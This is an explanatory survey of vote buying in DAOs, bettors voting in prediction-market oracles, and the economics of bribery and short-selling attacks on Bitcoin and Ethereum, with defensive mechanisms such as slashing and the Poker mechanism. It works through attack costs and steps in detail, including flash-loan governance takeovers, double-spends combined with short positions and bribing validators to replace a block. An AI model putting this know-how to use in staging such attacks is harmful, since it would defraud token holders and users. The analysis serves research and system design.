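Arbitrum's delegates disagreed about how to respond to vote buying. LobbyFi was then the largest delegate, with nearly 20 million votes. In Arbitrum's *DAO Discussion*, some contributors suggested that candidates who buy votes should have to divide them evenly among several candidates rather than keep them all. Others wanted to cap bought votes or opposed a ban. A cap would limit a seller that operates openly, like LobbyFi, but a buyer could get around it by using several sellers or hiding the purchase.

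Other markets have had too few votes for sale to be dangerous on their own. Paladin Lending lets people rent votes without borrowing the tokens, but Feichtinger and colleagues found that it didn't have enough tokens available for an attack. *An analysis of the role of vote buying in DAO governance* compares several such services and notes that some purchases may be altruistic. For instance, a project's supporters might buy votes to fund useful work.

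The most expensive known attacks have involved buying or borrowing the tokens themselves. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency. The attacker needed the votes only for a moment, like an investor who borrows shares for a record date. The attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker about $76 million.

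Even buying votes permanently can be very cheap if few tokens are in active use. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an attacker spent about $951 on tokens that controlled the vaults of Term Labs, a lending project, then passed malicious proposals and took about $8.5 million. The software worked as designed, but the design gave control of the vaults to anyone who could buy a majority of a thinly traded token.

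### Oracle voters who have bets

A voter who has bet on the result has a reason to vote for it even if nobody bribes her. This can happen at Polymarket, which relies on an oracle called UMA when users dispute how a contract should settle. People who own UMA's token vote on the answer, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. Some voters may also hold the contract, so they would profit from a particular answer.

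Suppose a UMA voter has contracts that will pay $100,000 if the answer is "no". She thinks the true answer is "yes" and expects most people to vote that way, so voting "no" would cost her $500 for being in the minority. It is still worthwhile if her vote raises the chance of a "no" result by more than half a percentage point. Someone with a few tokens has too little influence for that, but someone with a few percent of the votes may have enough. Unlike a DAO member who votes for a bad proposal, she doesn't share the losses from a wrong answer, which fall on the people who lose their bets.

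She also risks reducing the value of her tokens, because an oracle that gives false answers will lose customers. That risk is smaller when the question is ambiguous. In 2025 Polymarket offered a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He then appeared in matching trousers and a single-breasted jacket with patch pockets on the chest. *SoK*, a review of decentralised prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), notes that the media couldn't agree on whether this was a suit.

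UMA's voters eventually settled on "no". An honest person could have voted either way, so the result doesn't show whether anyone voted to win their own bet. The problem is also hard to police, because outsiders can't prove that a vote was wrong and often can't prove that the voter had a bet under another account.

Polymarket has since written some contracts more carefully. Rahman and colleagues mention one on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug, which included a paragraph defining a hug. In August 2025, UMA limited the right to propose answers for Polymarket's contracts to an approved list of users. This should prevent some careless proposals, but token holders still vote on disputes and can still bet on the outcomes. Clearer definitions do more to limit these voters' influence because they leave fewer questions to a vote.

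### Whether vote markets show how much people care

Ordinary voting gives the same weight to someone who barely cares about a decision and someone it would ruin. James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and James Coleman defended vote trading in the 1960s because it lets people express the strength of their preferences.

Their argument can work in a small group. Suppose a committee votes on new street lights that are worth $100 each to two members but would cost the third $1,000. The lights win by two votes to one, leaving the group $800 worse off. If the third member buys one of the other votes for $150, the lights lose, and the buyer and seller both gain. The group as a whole is better off too, although the remaining member loses $100 and gets nothing in return. William Riker and Steven Brams later criticised vote trading for this kind of side effect.

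The price is informative here because the seller knows her vote is pivotal and so asks for at least the $100 she would give up. Dekel and colleagues point out that in a large vote, a person whose vote isn't pivotal will sell it regardless of which outcome she prefers. If Julia thinks her vote can't change the result, she will take $1 for it whether the proposal would cost her $100,000 or $100. The price then reflects how much the buyers care about the result, but not how much the sellers do.

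Buying votes doesn't always lead to a worse decision. In the example with parties X and Y, a victory for Y is worth $9,300 to Y and its supporter combined, while a victory for X is worth $7,400 to its side. By that measure, buying votes produces the better result and campaign promises produce the worse one. But if Y's supporter preferred it by only $100, Y would still win by buying votes, even though its victory would be worth only $4,300 in total.

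A market for votes would work better if each side's budget matched the total its supporters stood to gain. People might pool their money to buy votes for the side they prefer, but each has a reason to let the others pay. A company seeking a large favour doesn't have this problem, so it can outbid thousands of people even when their combined losses would exceed its gain.

Quadratic voting is another attempt to limit the power of wealthy voters. In a DAO, it usually means that a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, while 100 people with 100 tokens apiece get 1,000 votes in total. Austgen and colleagues show that this can make bribery cheaper, because small holders' votes count for more but may not cost more to buy.

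Requiring unanimity would make every voter pivotal, so a buyer would have to pay each of them at least what they stood to lose. It would also give everyone a veto, so in a DAO with 10,000 members, one person could block a proposal that the other 9,999 wanted, or demand a large payment to let it pass.

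## Bribing and short-selling blockchains

The DAOs in the last section run on blockchains, which also depend on continuous voting. The computers that keep copies of a blockchain's ledger must agree on which blocks of transactions count. In a proof-of-work system such as Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle. The winner adds a block and collects new coins and transaction fees, but keeps them only if other miners build on that block. Miners are supposed to extend the longest chain, and work on any other chain normally earns nothing. In a proof-of-stake system, which Ethereum has used since 2022, validators deposit coins, then take turns to propose blocks and vote on them. They earn rewards for prompt votes that match the accepted chain, and can lose their deposits if they sign two conflicting blocks, a penalty called slashing.

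Someone who controls most of the mining power can still rewrite recent history. In a double-spend, the attacker pays a merchant, waits for the goods and then publishes a longer chain that leaves out the payment. Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued in 2008 that anyone with that much power would earn more by mining honestly than by undermining the value of their own coins.

### The short-selling argument

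Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, reply that an attacker can profit from the fall in value. Their argument needs four things to be true:

- Anyone can join the system under an anonymous identity, so the system can't rely on the police to find an attacker.
- Somebody outside the system can raise, at least temporarily, about as much money as the whole system is worth.
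- The system's security depends on participants avoiding some action because it would lose them money, and that action would at least raise the chance of a visible failure.
- The attacker can bet against the coin in a market that would survive the attack. (Ford and Böhme don't count this as a separate assumption, because a rich enough attacker could create the market.)

The attacker joins, behaves well for a while and quietly sells the coin short elsewhere. The attack then loses money inside the system and makes money outside it. It is profitable overall if

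*short position × expected fall in price > cost of the attack*

Suppose an attack costs $400 million and has a 50 percent chance of cutting the coin's price by 40 percent. The expected fall is 20 percent, so the attacker needs a short position of more than $2 billion to expect a profit. Earlier writers called one version of this strategy a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to contaminate the gold in Fort Knox so that his own becomes more valuable.

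Ford and Böhme conclude that an open system designed to be secure only against self-interested attackers is "actually just insecure". They think designers might as well prepare for participants who might do anything, which computer scientists call Byzantine behaviour.

The first part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. If higher penalties raised the cost of the attack from $400 million to $4 billion, the attacker would need to short $20 billion of the coin instead of $2 billion. Few markets could absorb that without the price falling first. So incentives inside the system still provide some protection, and how much depends on how large a bet the side market allows.

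### How well the premises hold

An attacker has to stay hidden while attacking and while collecting on the bet. Mining on the necessary scale takes warehouses of specialised machines, and a large short position on a regulated exchange leaves a record of who held it. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, thinks organising such an attack would probably count as market manipulation in the United States, although privacy tools could make the organiser hard to identify. Ford and Böhme accept that their argument may not apply to a closed group whose members can sue each other, or to a national currency with identity checks.

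The premise about outside wealth is easy to satisfy for a small coin and much harder for Bitcoin. But an attacker may need well under the value of the whole system, because renting or bribing the existing participants can be far cheaper than outspending them.

Security might also depend less on self-interest than the argument assumes. Ford and Böhme suggest that people may need rewards to join a system but then mostly behave honestly once they have a stake in it. Newman is sceptical, and points out that few miners left F2Pool, a large pool whose members combine their work and share the rewards, after it manipulated the timestamps on its blocks. But that was a minor offence, and the same miners might have refused to help destroy the currency.

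The argument also requires enough people to take the other side of the bet. Ford and Böhme mention this only in passing, assuming that some people will believe the system is secure and bet on it. As with Ana's contract on the auction price, a buyer who suspected an attack would pay much less for the coin. But millions of people trade large cryptocurrencies for other reasons, and an attacker can hide among them by building the position slowly.

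*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023), which Ford himself co-wrote, objected that the original argument relied on financial instruments that were missing or not well established. The objection is fair for most small coins but not for Bitcoin. Newman reports that outstanding Bitcoin options had stayed above $5 billion for three years. An attacker with bearish positions on a tenth of that amount would gain about $250 million if the price halved.

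Small coins are cheap to attack but hard to short, and the reverse is true of large ones, which makes it harder to profit from shorting a coin and then attacking it. Ford and Böhme expect this protection to weaken over time, because derivatives markets develop as a currency grows.

### Bribing miners who are too small to matter

Newman starts from the economist Eric Budish's assumption that an attacker who has to bribe miners must compensate them for everything they would lose if the currency collapsed. If miners expect to lose nearly four years of income, the bribes would total more than 1.2 million bitcoins, or slightly over 5 percent of all bitcoins in existence.

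Newman argues that most of this payment is unnecessary. Like Julia with her DAO vote, a small miner is very unlikely to decide the result, so the attacker has to cover only a tiny part of that miner's loss from a collapse, plus the mining income the miner gives up during the attack. Spreading mining power among more people can therefore make an attack cheaper.

He estimates the cost of rewriting about a day of Bitcoin's history, using 2023 prices:

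| | Each bribed miner has up to 5% of mining power, and 60% of the total joins | Each bribed miner has up to 3%, and 80% of the total joins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | up to $310 million | about $33 million |
| Highest possible cost | about $60 billion | up to $21 billion |

The two costs differ so much because the bribes depend on how the attack is going. While the attacker's chain is well ahead, no single miner matters much and the bribes stay small, but if the two chains are close, each miner is more likely to decide the result and wants more money. Newman thinks the attacker might insure against the expensive case, but an insurer seems unlikely to take on a $60 billion liability to help someone destroy Bitcoin. Without insurance, the attacker needs enough money to make the promise to pay believable, much like the briber in a P + epsilon attack.

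Large miners are harder to bribe because each has a real chance of stopping the attack. In one of Newman's examples, two miners, each with 15 percent of the mining power, could together prevent it. But a pool operator who keeps 1 percent of the pool's income suffers only 1 percent of its losses and may still control all its mining power, so even a very large pool could be cheap to corrupt.

The attacker can combine a short sale with a double-spend. Suppose the coin costs $50,000. The attacker buys 1,000 coins, borrows another 1,000 and sells all 2,000 for $100 million. The attack then erases the sale of the first 1,000, and the attacker repays the loan with the recovered coins. The profit is $50 million before the cost of the bribes. It stays the same even if the recovered coins have become worthless, because the attacker owes the lender coins, not dollars.

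Zhang and colleagues formalized the general argument using outside bribes instead of short sales. An attacker uses a contract on another blockchain to offer participants a share of the profits from a double-spend. Each person who joins puts down a deposit, and the attack starts only if a majority joins. Otherwise everyone carries on as normal and gets their deposit back.

Joining is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better if enough other people join. Zhang and colleagues prove that once everyone has joined, anyone who leaves alone is worse off. But they assume that a successful attack always pays participants more than honest behaviour would, and they acknowledge that a steep fall in the coin's price could reverse this. They therefore show how an attacker could organise a profitable attack, but not that attacks on real blockchains are generally profitable.

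### Attacks that need no outside bet

The size of the outside bet depends on the cost of the attack, which is zero or negative in some models. Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, study a miner who secretly builds an alternative chain. When the secret chain becomes longer than the public one, other miners switch to it and the attacker collects all the rewards from the secret chain.

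Suppose the network normally produces ten blocks in 100 minutes, and the attacker has 60 percent of the mining power. The attacker would expect to earn the rewards from six blocks by mining honestly. If the attacker mines alone in secret instead, it still produces six blocks at the same cost, and the network later discards the four blocks that the other miners produce.

The attacker's six blocks earn more than they otherwise would because ten blocks' worth of transactions compete for the space in six, and the attacker can choose the ones that pay the highest fees. The attack makes money even without double-spending. Someone with just under half of the network's computing power can do the same by adding or renting machines.

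The extra profit depends on full blocks, since users have little reason to pay high fees when there is room for every transaction. Gans and Halaburda also assume that the attack doesn't affect the coin's price. That is plausible for short bursts that nobody notices, but not for an attack that causes a panic. A short-seller would profit from the panic, and if the attack's direct cost were close to zero, even a small bet would make it worthwhile.

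*Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) models another attack that requires no bribes or outside bets. A majority of participants agrees to ignore everyone else and share all the rewards. If the group has 60 percent of the power, a member who received 6 percent of the rewards now receives 10 percent. People join partly because they fear being excluded. The model assumes that the group excludes too few people to be detected. Yeo and Zhang cite Ford and Böhme's argument to explain why a fall in the coin's price might not deter attackers, but their own proof doesn't include short-selling.

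### Replacing an Ethereum block

In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) calculate that a briber could replace a recent Ethereum block by paying validators less than 0.09 ether in total, or about $334. They argue that many people mistake the validators' deposits, about $115 billion in 2025, for the cost of an attack.

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. One validator proposes a block in each slot, and about one in 32 of all validators vote on it. Suppose someone else has just published a block containing profitable transactions, and the briber is due to propose the next two. The briber could then take three steps:

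1. In the current slot, the briber pays validators to vote for the previous block instead of the new one.
2. In the next slot, the briber proposes a rival to the new block and pays validators to vote for it.
3. In the slot after that, the briber adds another block to the rival branch. Ethereum temporarily gives a punctual new block extra weight, equal to 40 percent of one slot's votes.

If the rival branch now has at least as much support as the original, the other validators switch to it. Let *α* be the briber's share of all the stake (the deposited coins), and *β* the share of everyone else's stake whose owners accept the bribe. The attack works if

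*2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β*

The left side counts two slots of honest votes for the original block. The right side counts the extra weight and one slot of votes from the briber and the bribed validators. For a briber with 10 percent of the stake, this becomes

*1.8(1 − β) ≤ 0.5 + 0.9β*

so *β* must be at least 1.3/2.7, or about 48 percent.

The inequality implies that the briber and the bribed validators together always need about 53 percent of the stake. A briber with more stake has to recruit fewer validators and also gets far more chances to attack, since the attack requires the briber to have two slots in a row immediately after someone else's block.

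| Briber's share of the stake | Approximate value | Share of other stake that must accept | Opportunities per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 billion | 53% | 0.7 |
| 10% | $11.5 billion | 48% | 65 |
| 20% | $23 billion | 42% | 230 |
| 30% | $35 billion | 33% | 454 |

The bribes are tiny because a validator gives up only the reward for a single vote. With roughly a million validators, about 30,000 vote in each slot, so $334 is about a cent each. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues note that someone who controls the order of transactions in a typical block can make much more than $334. The threat of slashing doesn't deter the bribed validators, since none of them has to sign two conflicting votes.

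Besides the $334, the briber needs a great deal of stake to get regular opportunities, although the attack doesn't use it up. Almost half of the remaining stake must also belong to people who will take any profitable bribe. The largest staking organisation, Lido, accounted for about 24 percent of all stake, and a cent per vote would hardly cover the cost of changing its software, let alone the damage to its reputation. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect that software could eventually accept such offers automatically, which would remove much of the inconvenience, but large operators would still have reputations to protect.

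Taking over Ethereum would cost far more than replacing one block. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues examine a briber with 23.9 percent of the stake who pays other validators to leave until the briber's share reaches 33 percent, which could be enough to stop Ethereum from finalising new transactions. The briber would have to pay each departing validator about 9.23 ether to make up for years of lost rewards. Paying about 318,000 validators would cost roughly $13 billion at September 2025 prices.

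The remaining validators, including the briber's, would earn higher rewards, but never enough to cover the bribes, so the briber would need another source of profit, such as a short position. Validators could also take the money and rejoin under new addresses. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying the bribes in instalments for as long as the validators stay out.

The proposed defences differ for the two attacks. Finalising each block almost immediately would prevent anyone from replacing it later, and making validators wait much longer to withdraw their deposits would make leaving more expensive. Ethereum could also reward people who expose bribes, or pay higher rewards for honest votes. Higher rewards would raise the price of every bribe, but would probably require Ethereum to issue more coins.

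### Deposits that lose their value

Confiscation is a stronger deterrent against validators who sign conflicting blocks, because their signatures prove what they did. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) analyses when confiscation is enough to defeat bribery.

If rule-breakers don't lose a deposit, a briber can undermine honest behaviour by paying people to break the rules whether or not the attack succeeds. If everyone else is honest, one person's misbehaviour does no harm, so that person gains by taking the bribe. Confiscating deposits prevents this as long as each bribe is worth less than the deposit the recipient would lose. Everyone then does best by staying honest if they expect the others to.

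But deposits are held in the blockchain's own coins, which may be worth much less after an attack. Suppose a briber offers $20,000 in cash to a validator with a $100,000 deposit, and a successful attack would cut the coin's price by 90 percent.

| What the validator expects others to do | Value of the confiscated deposit | Gain or loss from taking the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
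| Take bribes | $10,000 | +$10,000 |

If the validator is too small to stop the attack, refusing the bribe saves only a deposit that has already lost most of its value. Everyone staying honest and everyone taking the bribe are therefore both Nash equilibria. Karakostas and colleagues prove that the more an attack lowers the coin's price, the smaller the bribes needed to sustain the second equilibrium.

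This result makes short-selling more dangerous. A short-seller wants the price to fall as far as possible, and the same fall makes validators cheaper to bribe. The hard part is convincing validators that the attack will succeed. Deposits in a more stable currency would keep their value, though validators would then have to tie up money outside the system.

Karakostas and colleagues also estimate the largest bribery budget that deposits can withstand. Creating two conflicting final histories requires at least a third of the validators to sign both, so they take a third of all deposits as the limit. In January 2024 this came to $21.5 billion for Ethereum, $11.6 billion for Solana and only $30 million for Polkadot. Below the limit, there is an equilibrium in which some people take bribes but too few for the attack to work. The corrupt equilibrium may still exist, so these figures aren't the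 minimum cost of an attack.

Confiscating deposits also depends on someone recording the evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that validators who control the blockchain could keep proof of their own misconduct out of it until they had withdrawn their deposits. And no deposit can deter misconduct that leaves no proof, such as ignoring somebody's transactions.

### When a system can punish only the attacker

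Ideally, a blockchain would confiscate an attacker's resources without reducing the value of anyone else's. *The economic limits of permissionless consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) calls such a system "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" and proves when it is possible.

| Network | Honest participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Sometimes inactive | Impossible if the attacker has at least half of the resources |
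| Sometimes unreliable | Always active | Impossible if the attacker has at least a third |
| Reliable | Always active | Possible with proof of stake and slashing if the attacker has less than two thirds |

The top-row result rules out this kind of protection for Bitcoin and other typical longest-chain systems. The bottom-row result supports the common belief that Ethereum became more secure when it moved to proof of stake. The analysis also helps justify some of Ethereum's rules, including long waits for withdrawals and penalties for inactivity. A deposit that has left the system can't be confiscated, and inactive validators make it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary absence.

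Taking an attacker's deposit works against short-sellers in two ways. First, the profit from the short position has to cover the lost deposit. If an attacker lost a third of Ethereum's $115 billion in deposits and the attack cut the price by 20 percent, the attacker would need a short position of more than $190 billion to break even. Second, the price might fall less if the system punished the attacker and left everyone else's coins alone. No protocol can guarantee a smaller fall, though, since traders may panic even after a successful defence.

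### Security without payments

Bitcoin can't single out attackers this way because its rules treat their blocks like any others. In *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024) show that higher mining rewards don't solve the problem. If an attacker can rent machines at the same cost as honest miners and the coin keeps its value, mining rewards of any size cover the cost of the attack. Like Newman, they find that bribing small miners can cost almost nothing.

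Stubborn Nakamoto is a proposed system that uses Bitcoin's mining process but doesn't rely on payments for its security. Bitcoin's software abandons its current record whenever a longer chain appears, but a computer running Stubborn Nakamoto never reverses a transaction it has finalised. Before finalising anything, it waits long enough to detect whether another honest computer might have accepted a conflicting record, and it stops if one might have.

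Leshno and colleagues prove that even an attacker with unlimited money and computing power can't make honest computers finalise conflicting records. They assume that messages always arrive within a known time. An attacker may still be able to halt the system, and people would then have to help it recover.

This protects a merchant from a double-spend, but it may not stop a short-seller. Ford and Böhme's attacker needs only a visible failure that lowers the price, and a payment network that stops working for a day could be enough. The design would still make the attack less profitable by preventing theft, and the price might recover quickly if users knew their money was safe.

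### Why large attacks have been rare

Leshno and colleagues report that no attack of this kind has succeeded against Bitcoin or Ethereum, but that attackers have hit many smaller currencies that use Bitcoin's design. Most known attacks are double-spends, and none on a major blockchain appears to have relied on a short position for profit.

Leshno and colleagues emphasise that the people who use a blockchain can override its ledger. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and the community changed the ledger to return the money. Some users rejected the change and kept the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, whose community opposes such interventions. Attackers later rewrote Ethereum Classic's history several times but never Ethereum's. This may suggest that a community's willingness to intervene deters attacks, but Ethereum Classic was also much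 smaller and so much cheaper to attack.

Reversing an attack takes away what the thief stole on the blockchain, but not what a short-seller has already earned elsewhere. Newman doubts that a community could usually act before an attacker cashed out. The community also has to agree on which version of the ledger is correct, which is the problem the blockchain was supposed to solve.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks are hard to organise because every participant has to hear about the offer, and that some people would refuse it on principle. They also think participants fear a fall in the coin's price. That fear should deter large miners and validators more than small ones, who have little influence over whether the price falls. Ford and Böhme attribute the rarity of attacks to risk aversion and other practical costs.

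Yeo and Zhang think the most likely reason nobody has observed the censorship attack they describe is that it can go unnoticed. This can't explain the lack of short-selling attacks, which work only if other people notice the damage. A better explanation is that a short seller has to do several difficult things at once: gain control of a large blockchain, build a very large bet without moving the price, and collect the winnings without being caught. Bitcoin's long record of safety is only partly reassuring, because in its early years hardly anyone could have bet billions of dollars against it.

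## Mechanisms designed to withstand outside stakes

Most designers know that participants may have outside stakes, but not who has them or how large they are. People who run a blockchain, for example, can't see how much money others have bet against it. Designers can still prove results about a mechanism if they assume a limit on those stakes.

### Stakes smaller than the margin

The mechanism's guarantee still holds if every outside stake is worth less than the incentive margin. Suppose a surveyor, Karen, reports whether a roof is sound and earns a fee only if a later inspection confirms her report. The seller of the house secretly offers her money to call the roof sound.

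If Karen is certain that the roof is bad, lying costs her the whole fee. If she is 75 percent sure, lying cuts her chance of earning the fee from 75 percent to 25, so it costs her half the fee on average. To keep her honest, the fee must be more than the bribe divided by 2*c* − 1, where *c* is her confidence.

| Bribe | Fee needed if she is certain | 75% sure | 60% sure | 51% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
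| $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |

The fee grows in proportion to the bribe, and without limit as her confidence approaches 50 percent. (Lies in very close cases do less harm, since her honest answer was almost as likely to be wrong.)

Forecasts have the same weakness at every level of confidence. Ben could misstate his snow forecast by one percentage point at a cost of one cent, so if he had a stake in his report, no finite payment would make him perfectly honest. A designer can only limit how far the resulting decision goes wrong.

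### Advisers who care about the decision

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) work out that limit in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*. In their main example, a city asks 20 experts for the probability of a severe flood in the next five years and has a total budget of $5 million to pay them. The city plans to spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for each percentage point in their average forecast.

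Suppose one of them, Leo, owns 2 percent of a construction company that makes a 5 percent profit on the barriers. He gains a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. The proposed payment rule is equivalent here to the quadratic scoring rule, and reporting *r* instead of his true belief *p* costs him

*β(r − p)²/(6n)*

where *β* is the budget in millions of dollars and *n* is the number of experts. His best report turns out to be 6 percentage points too high. That costs him $150 in expected fees, earns him $300 through his shares and adds $300,000 to the city's spending.

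If several experts have stakes that push the same way, the total effect, in millions of dollars, is

*extra spending = 30,000γ/(βn)*

where *γ* is the sum of their stakes per dollar of spending. Doubling the budget halves the distortion. Adding experts also helps, but only if the new ones have no stake. With 100 experts and the same budget, Leo alone would add only $60,000. But if every expert owned as many shares as he does, they would all report 6 points too high and the city would overspend by $6 million, whether it had 20 experts or 100. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on the experts' combined stakes, which is hard to justify if they all work in the same industry. Wüthrich and colleagues also note that spreading a fixed budget over more people gives each less reason to research the question.

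The distortion grows with the square of the decision's sensitivity to the reports. If the city spent $2 million per percentage point instead of $1 million, Leo would have twice as much reason to exaggerate, and each point of exaggeration would add twice as much spending, so the overspending would be four times as large.

Wüthrich and colleagues extend this idea to decision rules of almost any shape. They prove that no mechanism with a finite budget can rule out manipulation unless it ignores the experts. Sudden jumps in the decision rule are especially dangerous. If the city spent an extra $100 million as soon as the average forecast passed some threshold, the error could be at least $6.25 million for some beliefs, no matter how small the stakes or how large the budget.

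Their remedy, the adaptive-payment mechanism, rewards accuracy more where a report has more effect on the decision. Suppose the city consults one expert and spends $30 million if the forecast is below 60 percent, $130 million if it is above 80 percent, and a steadily rising amount in between. Compared with a quadratic rule on the same budget, the adaptive rule makes the expert lose three times as much for a small misreport between 60 and 80 percent, and half as much elsewhere. Within that range, it cuts the distortion by two thirds. For a broad family of rules like this one, Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no mechanism can do much better.

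They also simulated the mechanism for a lender, using data from a study in which farmers in Uganda received loans of about $80 and other villagers predicted whether the farmers would repay. Lending to everyone would earn the lender a profit of 2 percent of the maximum loan. With 500 advisers per borrower, the profit rose to 3.75 percent, but that many advisers would hardly be practical for an $80 loan. With ten advisers, the profit was slightly lower than from lending to everyone, unless the lender responded less strongly to the advice.

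### Bribes that cost more than they bring in

Leo already owns his shares, so nobody has to pay for his stake. Wüthrich and colleagues show that when manipulation requires a briber to pay, a mechanism with a large enough budget can prevent it entirely.

Suppose the construction company offers an expert with no shares 0.1% of whatever the city spends. The expert would exaggerate as Leo did and raise spending by $300,000, which is worth $15,000 to the company. But the bribe would cost at least $30,000, because the city spends at least $30 million in any case. The paper's formula gives a sufficient budget of $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 or $1 million for 100. This result doesn't depend on the experts settling on a favourable equilibrium, which matters because P + epsilon attacks exploit unfavourable ones.

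The protection depends on the form of the bribe. The company in the model has to offer a share of all the city's spending, including money the city would have spent anyway. If it could offer a tenth of a percent of only the extra spending, it would pay $300 to gain $15,000. To do this, it would need a rough idea of what honest experts would recommend, which a construction company may well have. The required budget also grows without limit as the city's minimum spending approaches zero.

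### Nonbossy mechanisms

Some outside aims matter only when a bidder is choosing between equally good options. A broker who bids for two clients must do his best for each, but if several bids would serve one client equally well, he can choose the one that helps the other client. Second-price auctions often give him this choice, because a losing bidder can change the winner's price at no cost.

Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, ask which mechanisms can withstand such aims. A mechanism is nonbossy if no participant can change what others receive or pay without changing what they themselves receive or pay. The paper proves that truthful reporting is safe from every tie-breaking aim exactly when the mechanism is both nonbossy and truthful in the ordinary sense.

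For a single item, sequences of take-it-or-leave-it offers are the only such mechanisms that never leave an honest bidder worse off. A seller might offer the painting to Ana for $125 and, if she declines, to her rival for $100. Ana's answer can determine whether her rival gets an offer, but not the price he pays.

Fixing prices in advance reduces what the seller earns. If each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $200, these two prices earn the seller about $78 on average, the most that prices fixed in advance can earn. A second-price auction with the best minimum price would earn about $83. The loss is also about 6 percent for a seller who cares only about finding the person who values the painting most. The best sequence of offers for that goal finds a buyer who values it at $125 on average, compared with $133 in a second-price auction.

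The restriction is much tighter when everyone shares the same outcome, such as the site of a new hospital. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a truthful, nonbossy mechanism must then either let one person decide or choose from at most two outcomes.

None of this protects against a large enough bet. Ana values the painting at $100, so she should decline it at $125. If she still has the contract that pays her $50 when the price reaches $120, she will buy it, losing $25 on the painting but ending up $25 ahead. Nonbossiness ensures that Ana can't affect others at no cost to herself, but that cost can be less than the bet pays.

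A randomised version shows this limit more clearly. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction 99 percent of the time, and otherwise picks a bidder at random and offers the painting at a random price between $0 and $200. Ana's bid now always affects her own chance of winning, so the auction is nonbossy at almost no cost to the seller. If she knows that her rival will bid $150, raising her own bid from $100 to $120 costs her half a cent on average instead of nothing. That loss is enough to deter her if she is otherwise indifferent between the two bids, but it is too small to outweigh a $50 contract.

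### Private hands that stop a bribe

A designer can also try to stop the parties from agreeing on a bribe. In an example from *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026), a developer will earn £10 million from building a hotel unless an auditor reports evidence that the hotel would harm wildlife. The auditor can destroy evidence but can't invent it. The regulator could prevent a bribe by promising the auditor £10.1 million for evidence, which is more than the developer would offer, but the paper's "Poker mechanism" costs half as much.

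The regulator secretly gives the auditor and the developer each a random number between 0 and 1, called a hand. If the auditor reports no evidence, the regulator approves the hotel and pays nothing. If she reports evidence, the regulator rejects the hotel and compares the hands. In the simplest version, a player wins £10.1 million if their hand is at least twice the other player's. Each player wins a quarter of the time and neither wins the other half of the time, so the regulator pays an average of £5.05 million.

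Suppose the developer offers the auditor £5 million to destroy the evidence, which would leave the developer with £5 million too. A player with a hand of 1 refuses, because he has an even chance of winning the prize and that chance is worth £5.05 million. If the other player always accepts, anyone with a hand above about 0.99 refuses for the same reason.

Both players can work this out, so each knows that the other would accept only with a hand below 0.99. But a player with a hand of 0.99 has an even chance of beating such an opponent, and so also refuses. The cutoff therefore keeps falling, 1 percent at a time, until nobody accepts. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market, where an owner's willingness to sell suggests that the car is bad. Here, a player's willingness to take the bribe suggests that they have a weak hand and that the other player would do better to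 refuse.

The simple version fails if the players can hire a trusted go-between who asks for their hands and recommends the bribe only when neither would win the prize. Stapenhurst and Clausen replace the fixed factor of one half with a random one that nobody sees until the end. The go-between can then no longer tell who would win, and each player has a reason to exaggerate their hand. The average cost is the same. The paper proves that this version defeats every side deal its model allows, and that no mechanism can do so for less than half of the corrupt gain. If the regulator gives private information to only one side, the cost is at least 63 percent of that gain.

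With more auditors, the regulator's cost falls to the corrupt gain divided by the number of players, including the developer. If there were four auditors and a developer, the regulator would pay about £2 million in total, because a bribe needs everyone's agreement and any player with a strong hand can block it. This assumes that either all the auditors find the evidence or none do.

Paying the developer when evidence comes out weakens his reason to protect wildlife. The regulator can reduce this problem by giving the auditor better odds. In one example, this cuts the developer's average prize from about £2.5 million to £2.1 million and raises the total cost by only 1 percent.

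### What the Poker mechanism assumes

Stapenhurst and Clausen assume that the players care only about expected money, but risk-averse people would prefer a guaranteed bribe to a gamble. The players must look at their hands, have no way to prove them to each other, and be unable to give up their prizes in advance. The go-between can't use violence, and the dealer must be honest. People who interact repeatedly may also accept bribes to build a reputation for cooperating.

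The argument also requires players to reason through many rounds. In the hotel example, the cutoff is still about 0.95 after five rounds, so players who stopped there would agree to the bribe 90 percent of the time. A prize of £12 million would lower the cutoff after five rounds to 0.4, and they would agree only 16 percent of the time, but the average cost would rise to £6 million.

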